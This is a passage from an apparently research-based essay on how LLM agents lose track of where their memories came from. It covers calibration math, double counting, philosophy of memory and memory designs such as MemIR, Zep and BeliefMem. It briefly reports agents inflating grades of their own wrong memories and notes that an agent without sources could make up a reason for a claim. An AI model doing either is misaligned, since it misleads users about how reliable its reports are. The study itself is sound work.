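About two-thirds of the 0.011 comes from the test results, although they supply only a fifth of the claims, so their label is the most valuable in this example. Search results contribute almost nothing because they are about as reliable as the average claim.

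The agent that holds everything at 0.798 is perfectly calibrated, because 79.8 percent of its claims are true, but it would give the user's remark about the backup the same confidence as a passing test. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about models that state their confidence in an answer, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They saw a similar result when they trained a small Qwen model with a reward based partly on its Brier score. Its calibration error fell, but it got no better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

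The two losses need different remedies. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that a forecaster can correct poor calibration statistically after the fact but can't improve resolution that way. Telling the overconfident agent that a fifth of its memories are false could lower its score from 0.202 to 0.161. To reach 0.150, it needs information that distinguishes one claim from another. This may be why, in Zhan and colleagues' tests, a general warning about memory made agents avoid permitted actions as well as forbidden ones, while labels on individual memories did not.

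A hedge can supply some of that information too. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes how each way of grouping forecasts sets a minimum Brier score, which finer groups can lower. Suppose half of the users' claims contained a hedge and were true 55 percent of the time, while the other half were true 85 percent of the time. An agent that kept both sources and hedges would score 0.141. Keeping hedges such as "I think" would lower the score by 0.009, nearly as much as keeping all the source labels would.

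### When an agent must be 90 percent sure

Even a difference of 0.011 can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent acts on a claim only if it is at least 90 percent confident, and checks it first otherwise. Out of 1,000 claims, the agent with sources acts on the 200 from tests, of which 2 are false, and checks the other 800. The agent with one average confidence never reaches 90 percent, so it checks all 1,000, including its own test results. The agent that is certain of everything acts on all 1,000 and is wrong 202 times.

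The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If acting on a false claim costs *L* times as much as a check, acting costs (1 − *c*) × *L* on average and checking costs 1. The agent should therefore act when

*c* ≥ 1 − 1/*L*

A threshold of 90 percent makes sense when a mistake is ten times as bad as having to make a check. The table gives the total loss from handling 1,000 claims, counting each check as 1 and each mistake as 10, and assuming that a check always reveals the truth.

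| Cost of a mistake | Confidence needed to act | Agent with sources | Agent with one average | Agent certain of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 checks | 50% | 404 | 404 | 404 |
| 4 checks | 75% | 728 | 808 | 808 |
| 10 checks | 90% | 820 | 1,000 | 2,020 |
| 50 checks | 98% | 900 | 1,000 | 10,100 |
| 200 checks | 99.5% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40,400 |

When mistakes do little harm, all three agents act on every claim, so knowing the source saves nothing. It also saves nothing when a check takes so little effort, compared with the harm of a mistake, that even a test result should be checked. Between these extremes, knowing the sources saves a calibrated agent at most about a fifth of a check per claim. The harm from false certainty has no such limit, so for high-stakes actions, stopping an agent from treating its memory as certain matters much more than restoring each source.

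*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. The agent can reasonably send printed documents there without checking the address. Before sending something valuable, it should confirm the address, and if it can't, it should decline.

Real checks can also be wrong, and the researchers prove that this can make checking pointless. Suppose a user's claim has a 30 percent chance of being false and the available check is right 90 percent of the time. If the check confirms the claim, the chance that it is false falls to about 4.5 percent. That is still too risky if acting on a false claim would be more than 22 times as bad as abandoning the task. The agent should then abandon the task without running the check, since neither result would justify going ahead.

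### How confident agents are in their memories

The same researchers measured the confidence attached to 1,240 memory claims in a simulated environment where agents send messages and change phone settings. In many cases the world had changed since the agent stored the claim. The raw confidence had a Brier score and an average calibration error of 0.319 each. If an agent is certain of every claim, both measures equal the share of claims that are false. The agents therefore seem to have been almost completely certain of their claims, about 32 percent of which were false.

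The researchers then trained a statistical model to estimate how likely each claim was to be wrong, using its age, its source, any conflicting records and other features. This reduced the Brier score to 0.209. If 31.9 percent of the claims were false, an agent that gave every claim a confidence of 0.681 would have scored 0.217. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from removing overconfidence rather than from distinguishing true claims from false ones.

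The effect on actions was much larger than you would expect from the scores. With raw confidence, the system never ran a check and allowed harmful actions in 66 percent of cases. With the fitted estimates, it ran checks and allowed none. Small differences in score also mattered. Estimates based on a quarter of the training data scored 0.230 and allowed only 86 percent of the safe actions, while estimates based on all the data allowed every safe action. The researchers built the outdated claims into the test, and the model used many features besides the source, so the results don't show how much the source alone helped.

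Other measurements point to overconfidence. In *NOVA* (2026), four models answered questions using retrieved passages, and their average calibration error was above 0.4. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents were consistently more confident than their success rate justified, though their confidence still helped to rank their decisions. These agents could partly tell cases apart but stated the wrong probabilities, which is the opposite of the calibrated agent's problem in the example.

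Delay may also make confidence less informative. In the word-pair experiments by Ranjan and colleagues, the models were more confident in their correct answers when they responded straight away, but after a delay their confidence about a word's source meant little.

Claims in a memory store differ in reliability, as the worked example assumes. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (Owolabi, Gupta and Wang, 2026) examined 4,715 statements that a memory system at Meta had extracted from the profiles of 100 invented users. The profiles supported 77.9 percent of the statements about a user's values and beliefs, and 96.2 percent of the rest. Knowing which group a statement belongs to lowers the expected Brier score by only about 0.006.

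Yet the distinction helped the system decide what to store. With one confidence threshold for everything, 6.2 percent of the statements it kept were unsupported. A stricter threshold for values alone reduced this to 4.0 percent, while keeping about the same number of statements and an estimated 13 percentage points more of the facts in the profiles. The groups here are types of claim, not sources. The exact figures also depend on the judge: on a smaller set of statements about values, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered 84 percent supported and GPT-5 only 62 percent.

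### How one remark becomes two reports

An agent that has lost track of sources can also become more confident without learning anything. Suppose a backup is as likely to exist as not, and the user is right 70 percent of the time whether or not one exists. The user then reports a backup with probability 0.7 if there is one and 0.3 if there isn't. One report multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, raising them from even to 7 to 3, or 70 percent confidence.

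If the agent counts the same report twice, it multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3 again:

(0.7/0.3)² = 49/9, and 49/(49 + 9) ≈ 0.84

This would be correct if two independent users had agreed. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (2015) gives the general calculation, in which *n* independent sources raise the ratio to the power *n*. If the agent counts the report three times, it reaches 93 percent, above the 90 percent threshold for changing the staging server, even though the real probability is still 70 percent.

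The second report can be the agent's own restatement of the user's remark, saved as a new memory, as could happen in Mem0's sample program. Speaker labels don't prevent this double counting, because even correct labels would make it look as if the agent had confirmed what the user said. The second record also has to show that the agent's statement was based on the user's.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, tested how this kind of repetition affects answers. They put an outdated answer into four memory systems, including Mem0 and LangMem, and had each system retrieve it six times. In one version the system only read the record, while in another it also saved a new record derived from the old one after each retrieval, so a single source ended up with seven records. They then added a verified correction and asked 190 questions.

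| What happened before the correction | Gave the old answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Stored once, or stored once and read six times | 0% | 98% |
| Read six times, with a new record saved each time | 20–23% | 64–68% |

Writing the memory back caused harm even though no new evidence had arrived, whereas reading it caused none. Some of the harm may have occurred because a search returns only a few records, so copies of the old answer can displace the correction. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the model treated the copies as separate evidence. It also used planted answers, so it can't show how often such copies build up in normal use.

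Agents can add to the problem when they grade their own memories. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that overrate incorrect memories. The more inflated the grade, the more often the agent reuses the memory, and saving the result of that reuse can reinforce the mistake.

Counting every source only once is not always right either. If the user looks at the backup log again and reports the same thing, the second report adds some evidence, though less than a second person's would. For sources with normally distributed errors, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for the number of independent reports that *k* related ones are worth:

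*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the errors. Two copies have a correlation of 1 and count as one report, while two reports with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.3. Models vary in how they respond to repetition, but telling two strong models to count each source only once made them less accurate when the reports' errors were independent. An agent that has lost the sources can't tell whether two matching records justify 70 percent confidence, 84 percent or something in between.

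### When losing the source costs little

The calculations assume that the agent knows how reliable each source is. If it is wrong about this, source labels can make its estimates worse than having no labels. Suppose the agent in the first example believed that users were right 95 percent of the time, when the true figure was 70 percent. Its Brier score would rise from 0.150 to 0.175, which is worse than the 0.161 of the agent without source labels.

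The double-counting example also assumes even odds at the start. If 90 percent of nights end with a successful backup, one report from the user raises the probability to 95 percent, and counting it twice raises it to 98 percent. The second count is just as unjustified, but it changes the probability less.

If all sources were equally reliable, the variance between them would be zero and labels would not improve the score, though they would still help the agent avoid double counting. A label is also unnecessary when the agent can infer the source from the claim's content. "Tests pass" almost certainly came from a test, but "Staging is backed up" could have come from a user, a log or a web page.

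Sources also matter less when claims rarely conflict. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a memory that keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact and tested it on simulated reports that contradicted each other. It scored 67 out of 100 when it treated all reports as equally reliable and 100 when it used each source's true reliability, compared with 74 for believing the newest report. But on 385 questions about ordinary long conversations, believing the newest report worked about as well as updating probabilities, because people seldom contradicted what they had said earlier.

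## Whether a belief is still justified after its source is forgotten

Calibration concerns a whole set of claims, but philosophers more often ask whether a person has good enough grounds for a particular belief. If so, they call the belief justified. A belief can be justified but false, or true only by a lucky guess and so not justified. When someone has forgotten where a belief came from, it is hard to say whether they have also lost their grounds for it.

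### Two histories for one belief

The standard examples come from Alvin Goldman's *Internalism Exposed* (1999), which Feldman and Conee quote and answer in *Internalism Defended* (2001). In the first, Sally read in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for people. A year later she still believes it, but she can't remember where she read it and has seen nothing since that supports or undermines it. Goldman considers her belief justified and, if it is true, counts it as knowledge. In the second, Sally read about broccoli in the *National Inquirer*, a tabloid Goldman assumes is unreliable, and he denies that she is justified.

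Sally's state of mind today can be identical in both cases, with the same belief, confidence and general knowledge about vegetables, and no memory of the source. Only the history differs, so anyone who accepts both of Goldman's verdicts has to accept that a past Sally can't recall affects what she is justified in believing now. Goldman meant this as a challenge to internalism, which Feldman and Conee define as the view that two people who are exactly alike mentally are justified in believing the same things.

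An agent can end up in Sally's position after compaction. Suppose that in one run the deployment agent reads the backup log, and in another the user says, "I think staging was backed up last night." Compaction could reduce both histories to the same summary, including the line "Staging is backed up." With the same text in its context window, the same model starts from exactly the same state in both runs, whereas two real people would hardly ever match in every mental detail.

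### Keeping the original standing

Preservationists agree with Goldman's verdicts and hold that memory preserves whatever justification a belief had at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* distinguishes two claims called preservationism. The first is that a justified belief stays justified for as long as memory keeps it. The second is that memory can never add to a belief's justification. Many philosophers accept both, but someone can accept either without the other.

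The best argument for the first claim comes from long chains of reasoning. Someone at the fortieth step of a proof is no longer thinking about the grounds for the third. Tyler Burge, the best-known preservationist, wrote that "any reasoning in time must rely on memory". If a step lost its support as soon as the reasoner stopped thinking about its grounds, nobody could justify a conclusion by a long argument. This would also undermine ordinary knowledge, because people have forgotten their original evidence for most of what they know.

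The second claim explains the tabloid case. A belief that began without good grounds doesn't gain them by being remembered, or as one preservationist puts it, "garbage in, garbage out". The claim about the backup entered the history with the modest support of one person's uncertain recollection, and a summariser couldn't strengthen that support by deleting "I think".

Feldman and Conee's strongest reply gives Sally a second belief, that peas are healthy, which she learned from the *New York Times*. Her belief about broccoli came from the tabloid. She has forgotten both sources, and she reasonably thinks that she nearly always gets such beliefs from trustworthy ones. A preservationist has to count the belief about peas as justified and the one about broccoli as unjustified. But Sally has no way to tell them apart, and it would be unreasonable for her to give up one and keep the other.

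Preservationists also have trouble with news about a source that someone has forgotten. Sally may hear that the *Times* has retracted an article about vegetables without realizing that her own belief about broccoli rested on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dilemma this creates. If her belief is still justified, its justification comes from evidence she now knows is bad. If it isn't, she has lost her justification by learning something that, as far as she can tell, has nothing to do with broccoli.

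### Judging by what is left

The alternative is to judge Sally's belief only by the support she has for it now. Feldman and Conee think she is justified in both of Goldman's cases. Her recollection may be vivid and feel certain, and she probably has other support, such as having often heard that vegetables are healthy and knowing that her memory for this sort of thing is usually right. If she had no such support and no reason to trust her memory, they doubt that even the belief from the newspaper would be justified.

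They agree with Goldman that the Sally who read the tabloid doesn't know that broccoli is healthy. They class her belief as a Gettier case, named after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, in which a justified belief is true only by luck. She reasonably but wrongly assumes that she learned about broccoli from a good source, and her belief happens to be true anyway.

Feldman and Conee accept an odd consequence of this answer. Sally's belief was unjustified when she first read the tabloid, because she had a reason to distrust it, but the belief became justified after she forgot the tabloid. They explain that forgetting removed a defeater, a reason for doubt that cancels the support for a belief. They point out that Sally would be less reasonable if she remembered the tabloid and believed the claim anyway. In the sleeper effect, people lose a discounting cue in much the same way, and on this view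 they can be perfectly reasonable when the message starts to persuade them.

Many philosophers find this too generous. Thomas Senor objects that a belief shouldn't "become justified simply on the basis of being retained". He also argues that if forgetting good evidence doesn't make a belief less justified, forgetting a reason for doubt shouldn't make it more justified. This second argument has less force against Feldman and Conee, who think Sally needs some present support once she has forgotten her original evidence.

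Their answer also assumes that Sally knows she is usually careful about her sources, a condition many agents wouldn't meet. Zhan and colleagues found that models often give doubtful claims more authority when they store them. An agent that knew this about its own memory would have a reason to doubt a flat statement even if it had forgotten the particular warning. An agent that didn't know this might be as blameless as Sally, but it would lack her positive reason to trust its memory.

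### The road to Shangri La

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, turns the same approach into a general theory. A time-slice is a person at one moment. Hedden argues that what someone ought to believe now never depends directly on their earlier beliefs, only on the traces the past has left in their present state of mind. Hedden also argues that people should treat their own past and future beliefs just as they treat other people's, as evidence that may be good or bad.

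Hedden's main example is about a traveller to Shangri La. A fair coin decides whether the traveller goes by the mountains or by the sea. Travellers who come by the sea lose their memory of it as they arrive and gain a false memory of the mountains, while those who come by the mountains keep their real memories. This traveller knows the arrangement and in fact goes by the mountains. On the way, with the peaks in view, the traveller should be almost certain of the route. On arrival, the traveller has an apparent memory of mountains that would be there either way, so

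*P*(mountains | apparent memory) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The usual rule for updating beliefs, called conditionalization, gives a different answer. It says that a person who learns *E* should change their confidence in *H* to the confidence they previously had in *H* given *E*. The traveller learns nothing new about the route on arrival, so the rule provides no reason to become less certain. Hedden replaces it with the rule that people should believe whatever their current evidence supports, however they came to have it.

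An agent that knows how compaction works is in the traveller's position. Its summary could contain the line "Staging is backed up" whether the agent had read the log or only seen the user's guess. It can't tell which from the line, so its confidence should fall to a weighted average of the confidence each source would justify, even if it did read the log and was rightly certain an hour before.

The strongest objection is that Hedden leaves too little room to criticise how someone arrived at a belief. Suppose two people finish a long piece of reasoning in the same state of mind, but one made a serious mistake along the way. If only their present state matters, they are equally justified. Critics add that someone could throw away inconvenient evidence today and be immune from criticism tomorrow. Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that some rules of rationality apply to processes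 that take time, such as reasoning, and that Hedden's arguments don't count against these rules.

Hedden has since allowed that such rules may exist, provided that they rest on rules about single moments. A way of reasoning would then be good because it tends to give people better beliefs at each moment. On either account, someone can criticise a summariser for deleting "I think" without blaming the later step that reads the result, since that step may be reasoning as well as possible from the sentence it was given.

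### Reasons as clutter

In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman doubted that people should try to remember their reasons at all. People have limited memory and attention, he argued, and keeping a record of the grounds for every belief would clutter the mind. He thought it made more sense to reach a conclusion carefully, keep it and forget the reasons. On this view, Sally doesn't need to find new support for her belief about broccoli and can keep it until she has a positive reason to think it rested on bad grounds.

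Harman's position is a form of epistemic conservatism, the view that simply having a belief gives a person some reason to keep it. Matthew McGrath, who defends a version of this view, describes beliefs as "innocent until proven guilty". If Sally dropped her belief only because she couldn't remember its source, she would be changing her mind without learning anything new about broccoli.

Developers could make nearly the same case for compaction, since an agent that kept the grounds for every claim would soon fill its context window. But Harman's rule depends on people finding out when their grounds were bad, which is difficult without a record of those grounds. An agent that kept only the claim about version 4 couldn't connect it to the news that the forum post was wrong.

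Conservatives also have to explain why a belief that someone formed for no reason deserves the same benefit of the doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another puzzle, in which a demon creates Vic, an exact mental copy of a man called Ric. Vic has all of Ric's stored beliefs but has never believed anything before. His beliefs therefore have no conservative support at first, then gain it a moment later without any change in his mind. A new session that opens a notes file is a little like Vic, because it takes on claims it has never held before.

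Harman's premise about limited minds also applies only partly to software. Space in the context window is scarce, but disk space is cheap. The argument supports leaving most reasons out of the window, but it gives much less support to deleting them or to leaving out a label as short as "user's guess".

### When memory adds support

Jennifer Lackey's *Memory as a Generative Epistemic Source* (2005) uses two kinds of case to argue against preservationism, the widespread view that memory can't add anything to what a person knows. On this view, a person can know something by memory only if they already knew it, from some other source, when they acquired the belief.

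In one kind of case, people notice something only in retrospect. Someone drives past roadworks in the morning while thinking about dinner and forms no belief about them. That evening a friend asks whether the road is clear. The driver remembers the cones and diggers, and only then forms a justified belief about the roadworks.

In the other kind of case, the agent forgets a misleading reason for doubt. Suppose the deployment agent reads a log showing that staging was backed up, then gets a false alarm about the backup disk. While the alarm is unresolved, the agent shouldn't rely on the backup. If it then forgets the alarm but remembers the log entry, the claim that staging was backed up seems to become justified again.

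Senor (2007), in *Preserving Preservationism*, replies that a preservationist can reasonably resist these examples. In the false alarm case, the log supported the claim all along and the alarm only outweighed that support, so memory kept the old support without creating any. Others argue similarly that the driver in the roadworks case got the evidence by sight in the morning, and memory stored it until the driver formed a belief. These replies are fairly convincing, but memory still matters, because without the stored details the driver would have nothing to base the belief on.

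An agent can benefit as the driver did only if it has kept the original material. It might return to a log to check one thing and notice a timestamp that hadn't seemed relevant before. A summary would probably have left the timestamp out, because the summariser had no reason to keep it.

Sven Bernecker and Thomas Grundmann offer a different argument that memory can improve a belief. Forgetting details can leave someone with a simpler claim that is more likely to be true. "Staging was backed up at some point" can't be less likely than "staging was backed up last night", since the second can't be true without the first. A summary that drops the date may be more likely to be right, though less useful. But dropping "the user thinks" replaces a safe claim about what the user thinks with a riskier one about the server.

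In *Memory as an epistemically generative source* (The Brains Blog, 2019), the philosopher Jordi Fernández also argues that memory can generate justification. His argument concerns memories of events. When someone remembers seeing a log, he says, the memory's content includes the fact that it comes from that earlier experience. The original experience contained only the log, so memory has added content about its own origin, which people can be justified in believing if their memories are reliable. An unattributed memory such as "Staging is backed up" includes nothing about its origin.

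### Showing what entitles someone to a claim

Mahr and Csibra (2018), in *Why do we remember?*, propose that remembering episodes helps people explain to others why they believe something about the past, which may be part of the reason people remember events at all. Disputes about promises and debts often depend on particular events. A lender who knows that a neighbour owes them money but doesn't remember making the loan has little to say if the neighbour denies it. If the lender remembers handing over the money outside the station on Friday, they can describe it, and the neighbour has to respond to the details.

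Autonoesis, the sense of re-experiencing something from one's own past, is central to the proposal. Mahr and Csibra argue that it lets people know when they can vouch for a claim on their own authority. A witness who says "I saw it" takes responsibility for the claim in a way that someone who says "I heard about it" does not.

Hirst and Echterhoff (2018), in *More to episodic memory than epistemic assertion*, reply that people also remember together to form and maintain bonds. Old friends retell a shared holiday, for example, without anyone asking for evidence. On a rival account, episodic memory mainly helps people imagine future events, and its role in arguments would be a useful by-product. The sense of reliving an event is also an imperfect guide to whether a memory is accurate, since false memories can produce it too.

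These disagreements are about why humans have the ability. Whatever the answer, an agent needs some way to say where its beliefs came from, because its users will ask. If a colleague asks why the deployment agent thinks staging is backed up, "the user told me" gives the colleague someone to ask, and "I read the log at nine" gives them something to check. An agent that has only the summary can repeat the claim or make up a reason for it.

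### Memory or a message from an earlier stage

The right answer about the summary may depend on whether an agent that reads it is remembering or taking someone's word. Barnett's *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* describes a detective who concludes from clues that Professor Plum is the murderer. Later the detective reports this to the chief of police without thinking of the clues. The detective's belief still depends on how good the clues were, but the chief has never seen them and has to rely on reasons for trusting the detective. Years later, the detective has forgotten the whole case and finds "It was Plum" in an old diary. Barnett argues that the detective is now in the same position as the chief.

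The argument starts with two strangers, Sherlock and Clouseau, who each tell you something different. Sherlock has good reasons for his claim and Clouseau doesn't, but you have no evidence about which of them is more reliable. If you ought to believe Sherlock and ought not to believe Clouseau, you have to accept one claim and withhold belief from the other, although nothing you know favours either. That would be irrational, and you can't have an obligation to be irrational. The two beliefs must therefore be equally justified or equally unjustified.

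The argument fails for ordinary memory. You form one belief on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones, and on Wednesday you recall both conclusions without going over the reasons. You still remember the reasons, so you can review the bad ones and drop the second belief. But if you forget everything and then read both conclusions in a diary, without the pages that give the reasons, you are in the same position as in the Sherlock and Clouseau case.

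Before compaction, the deployment agent is like the detective who still has the clues, because the log or the user's remark is in its context window. After compaction, it is much more like the detective with the diary, because it has a sentence but can't see the grounds for it without looking elsewhere. The old log may still be on disk, but Barnett holds that clues on unread pages of a diary don't support the detective's belief. Feldman and Conee make a similar point about a train passenger with closed eyes, who could easily learn about the landscape by opening them but doesn't have that evidence yet.

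A summary can be even weaker testimony than a diary. The diary records a conclusion the detective reached, but the line about the backup may record something nobody concluded, because the user only guessed and the summariser shortened the guess. A later step therefore needs grounds to believe both that the summary matches the history and that the original claim was right.

The summary can arguably still be called memory. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if it functions as memory normally does. The summary seems to fit this description, because the software automatically puts it in front of the model and the agent uses it constantly. Kourken Michaelian objects that a notebook only stores text, whereas human memory rebuilds what it recalls. Compaction also rebuilds its material, so in this respect a summary is more like human memory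 than a notebook is. But this resemblance weakens the preservationist case for trusting the summary, because a process that rewrites claims may not preserve their justification.

The table compares what the main views imply when the agent reads "Staging is backed up" and has no other evidence about the backup.

| View | If the agent had read the log | If the user had only guessed |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is memory, and memory preserves standing | The claim keeps the log's support | The claim has only the guess's support |
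| The summary is memory, and only the present counts | Depends on the agent's reasons to trust its memory | The same as if it had read the log |
| The summary is memory, and beliefs are innocent until proven guilty | Keep the claim until there is a reason for doubt | Keep the claim until there is a reason for doubt |
| The summary is testimony, as Barnett treats a diary | Depends on the agent's reasons to trust its summaries | The same as if it had read the log |

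The preservationist verdict in the first row may well be right for someone who examines the whole history afterwards, but the agent can't apply it because it doesn't know which column it is in. For an agent deciding whether to change the staging server, it is more useful to treat the summary as testimony. The agent then has to consider how reliable its summaries are, which it may be able to find out. Barnett also limits the defence of preservationism to cases where the person still has the reasons in memory, and treats forgotten evidence as a harder problem.

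"Belief" here can mean a claim that the agent relies on when it decides what to do, so the agent doesn't have to be conscious. Developers can ask whether the text in front of it supports relying on that claim. It also doesn't matter whether the agent that reads the summary is the same agent that wrote it. Hedden imagines a teletransporter that destroys a traveller in New York and creates exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original traveller, but they can work out what each copy should believe without settling this, because they only need to know what evidence it has. Similarly, if developers start two sessions from one summary, and both read "Staging is backed up" and have the same other evidence, both have the same reasons to trust it or to check the log first.

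## Memory designs that keep the source attached

An agent that treats "Staging is backed up" as testimony needs a way to find out whose testimony it is. A memory system can put the source in the sentence itself, as in "the user thinks staging was backed up". It can also attach a provenance record, which is structured data linking the claim to its source, its time and the steps that produced it. A model can easily read a source stated in the sentence, but a later summary can easily omit it. Ordinary software can copy a provenance record unchanged through any number of rewrites, but the record can affect a decision only if the system includes it in the model's context.

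### Claims that must cite someone's words

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MemIR, a memory system based on the source-monitoring framework from psychology. MemIR first divides a conversation into pages and each page into spans, which are exact pieces of the original text. A language model then adds search cues, such as names, times and events, and finally writes claims, which are short standalone sentences. Each claim must list one to three supporting spans, and at least one of them must be something a speaker said on that page.

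For the deployment agent, one span would hold the user's words, "I think staging was backed up last night". The claim might read "Staging was backed up last night", with a pointer to that span. The claim would probably omit the speaker and the hedge, because the prompt tells the model to write "the underlying fact" and avoid sentences built on words such as "said" or "asked". MemIR's claims can therefore have source amnesia, and the system relies on the pointers to make up for it.

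When a question arrives, the software searches the claims, spans and cues by keyword, and also searches the claims and spans by meaning. It credits a matching span or cue to the claims linked to it, and discards the match if there are none. It then bundles each claim with its spans and cues and ranks the bundles. A model picks up to six bundles, or ten for very long conversations. The answering model receives each chosen claim with its evidence and dates, so hedges such as "I think" reach it without a further search. It is instructed to reply "insufficient evidence" if the evidence isn't enough.

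The rule about linked claims keeps stray text from being treated as fact, but it can also hide a warning. Suppose the user adds a minute later, "Don't quote me on that." A model following the prompt could skip this message because it contains no concrete fact. The message would stay in storage, but no search could retrieve it unless a claim cited it.

Jin and colleagues tested MemIR on BEAM-100K, a benchmark with 400 questions about 20 conversations of roughly 100,000 tokens each. With GPT-4.1 mini as the model, MemIR averaged 48.3 out of 100, and the next best system, SimpleMem, averaged 40.7.

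| Task in BEAM-100K | Mem0 | SimpleMem | MemIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting that the answer isn't there | 20.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Resolving contradictions | 18.4 | 20.6 | 32.3 |
| Using updated facts | 45.1 | 55.0 | 58.4 |
| Reasoning about time | 31.5 | 35.0 | 38.5 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 37.1 | 40.7 | 48.3 |

BEAM-100K measures more than source amnesia. Its ten tasks include summarising, following preferences and putting events in order, and none specifically tests whether a claim came from a user, a tool or the agent. The first task in the table accounts for about a third of MemIR's lead over SimpleMem, and some of that may come from the instruction to reply "insufficient evidence" rather than from the links. On LoCoMo, a benchmark with 1,540 questions about ten long conversations, MemIR did best on questions about a single fact. On questions that combine several facts, it scored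 70.2, behind SimpleMem's 73.8.

### Links that survive a merge

A pointer from each claim to one message isn't enough once the memory store merges and replaces claims. Zep (2026), the company behind the graph-based memory service that Kwon tested, gives the example of an agent that looks up a patient and finds "Patient has a penicillin allergy." The sentence draws on a hospital record, a laboratory report and something the patient typed into an intake chat. None contains that exact sentence, so software can't recover the link later by matching text.

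Zep stores every original input unchanged, as an "episode". A model extracts people and things, which become points in a graph, and facts, which become lines between those points. Each point and line is created with a list of the episodes it came from. If Zep identifies "J. Smith" and "John Smith" as the same person, it merges their entries and keeps both lists. When another episode repeats a fact, Zep adds that episode to the fact's list. When an episode contradicts a fact, Zep keeps the old fact, marks when it stopped being true, and records which episode contradicted it.

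With these lists, merging duplicate backup claims wouldn't lose a source. The merged fact, that staging has a backup, would have both the user's remark and the backup log on its list of episodes. A developer can also tag each episode, for example as verified or unverified, and limit a search to facts with at least one verified episode or to facts whose episodes are all verified. Zep suggests the looser filter for allergies, since missing a real one could harm the patient, and the stricter one for records of consent, since acting without consent is the worse mistake.

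The strict filter can reject a fact after it gains support. A fact about the backup that rests only on the log would pass, but if the user then mentioned the backup too, the fact would gain an unverified episode and fail. A list of episodes doesn't show whether each one is enough by itself or whether the fact needs all of them.

The company's account describes how the product works but doesn't include a test of whether the links improve agents' decisions. In Kwon's test, the facts Zep stored had lost their attributions, so an agent that reads only such a fact gains nothing from the links.

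### Several conclusions, each with a probability

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses uncertainty more directly than where a memory came from. It describes an agent that calls an online service several times and gets no reply. An ordinary memory might record that the service has failed, and the agent would then avoid the service and never find out that it was only busy. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations, each with a probability and identifiers for the messages that support it. When the agent searches its memory, it sees up to four competing conclusions and their probabilities.

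A language model rates how strongly each new message supports a conclusion. If the conclusion has probability *p* and the new evidence has strength *e*, the software updates it to

*p*′ = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)

with a ceiling of 0.99. This formula, called noisy-OR, treats each piece of evidence as a separate chance to establish the conclusion. Suppose the backup claim starts at 0.7 and the agent later repeats it in a message that the model also rates at 0.7. The probability rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, enough to pass a 90 percent threshold for changing the staging server. The formula has no term for whether the second message merely echoes the first. The stored identifiers could help software detect the echo, but only if it also knew that the agent's message came from the user's.

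Two other rules handle hearsay badly. A conclusion that is new to the memory can't start below 0.7, so an "I think" that the model rated at 0.4 would still enter at 0.7. When a message supports a competing conclusion, the old one drops to 0.25, however strong its evidence was. A single rumour that staging has no backup would therefore lower the log-confirmed conclusion that it has one from 0.99 to 0.25, while the rumour would enter at 0.7 or higher. Liao and colleagues point out that these numbers are the model's own confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

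The system still did well in testing. On LoCoMo with GPT-4o mini, its answers had an average F1 score of 42.4, compared with 35.2 for Mem0 when the researchers ran it and 41.0 in Mem0's published results. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, it completed 59.9 percent of tasks using half the available examples, while the best rival completed 54.0 percent.

When the agent saw every conclusion but not the probabilities, its LoCoMo score fell to 28.5 and its ALFWorld rate to 51.8 percent. Keeping only the most likely conclusion lowered the score further to 22.6 and the rate to 28.7 percent. Losing the information about uncertainty probably can't explain the whole drop, because Mem0 also stores single conclusions and scored well above 22.6 on the same LoCoMo questions. The reduced version may have been a poor memory system in other ways.

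Liao and colleagues also planted 102 badly wrong conclusions and then supplied a mixture of correct and misleading observations. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of the conclusions as a memory that kept one conclusion at a time. An agent with this kind of memory can correct a wrong initial conclusion, such as a user's mistaken guess. But a probability of 0.7 looks the same whether it came from a user or a log, so the agent can't tell which kind of check would show whether the conclusion is true.

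### A check before storage

A memory system can also try to keep bad claims out. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proposes a filter that asks a language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source text supports a new claim. The filter asks five times and stores the claim only if the average rating is at least 0.7. In principle, this could catch a claim that has lost its hedge. "The user thinks staging was backed up" should score near 1 against the user's remark, while "Staging is backed up" goes beyond what the user said.

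The tests didn't cover that case, because the planted errors mostly changed concrete details, such as the country someone had moved from. In the tests on two sets of real conversations, half of the candidate claims were deliberately wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the researchers report.

| Claims stored by Qwen 2.5 32B with the check | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Wrong share of what it stored |
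|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo conversations | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% |
| Multi-Session Chat conversations | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |

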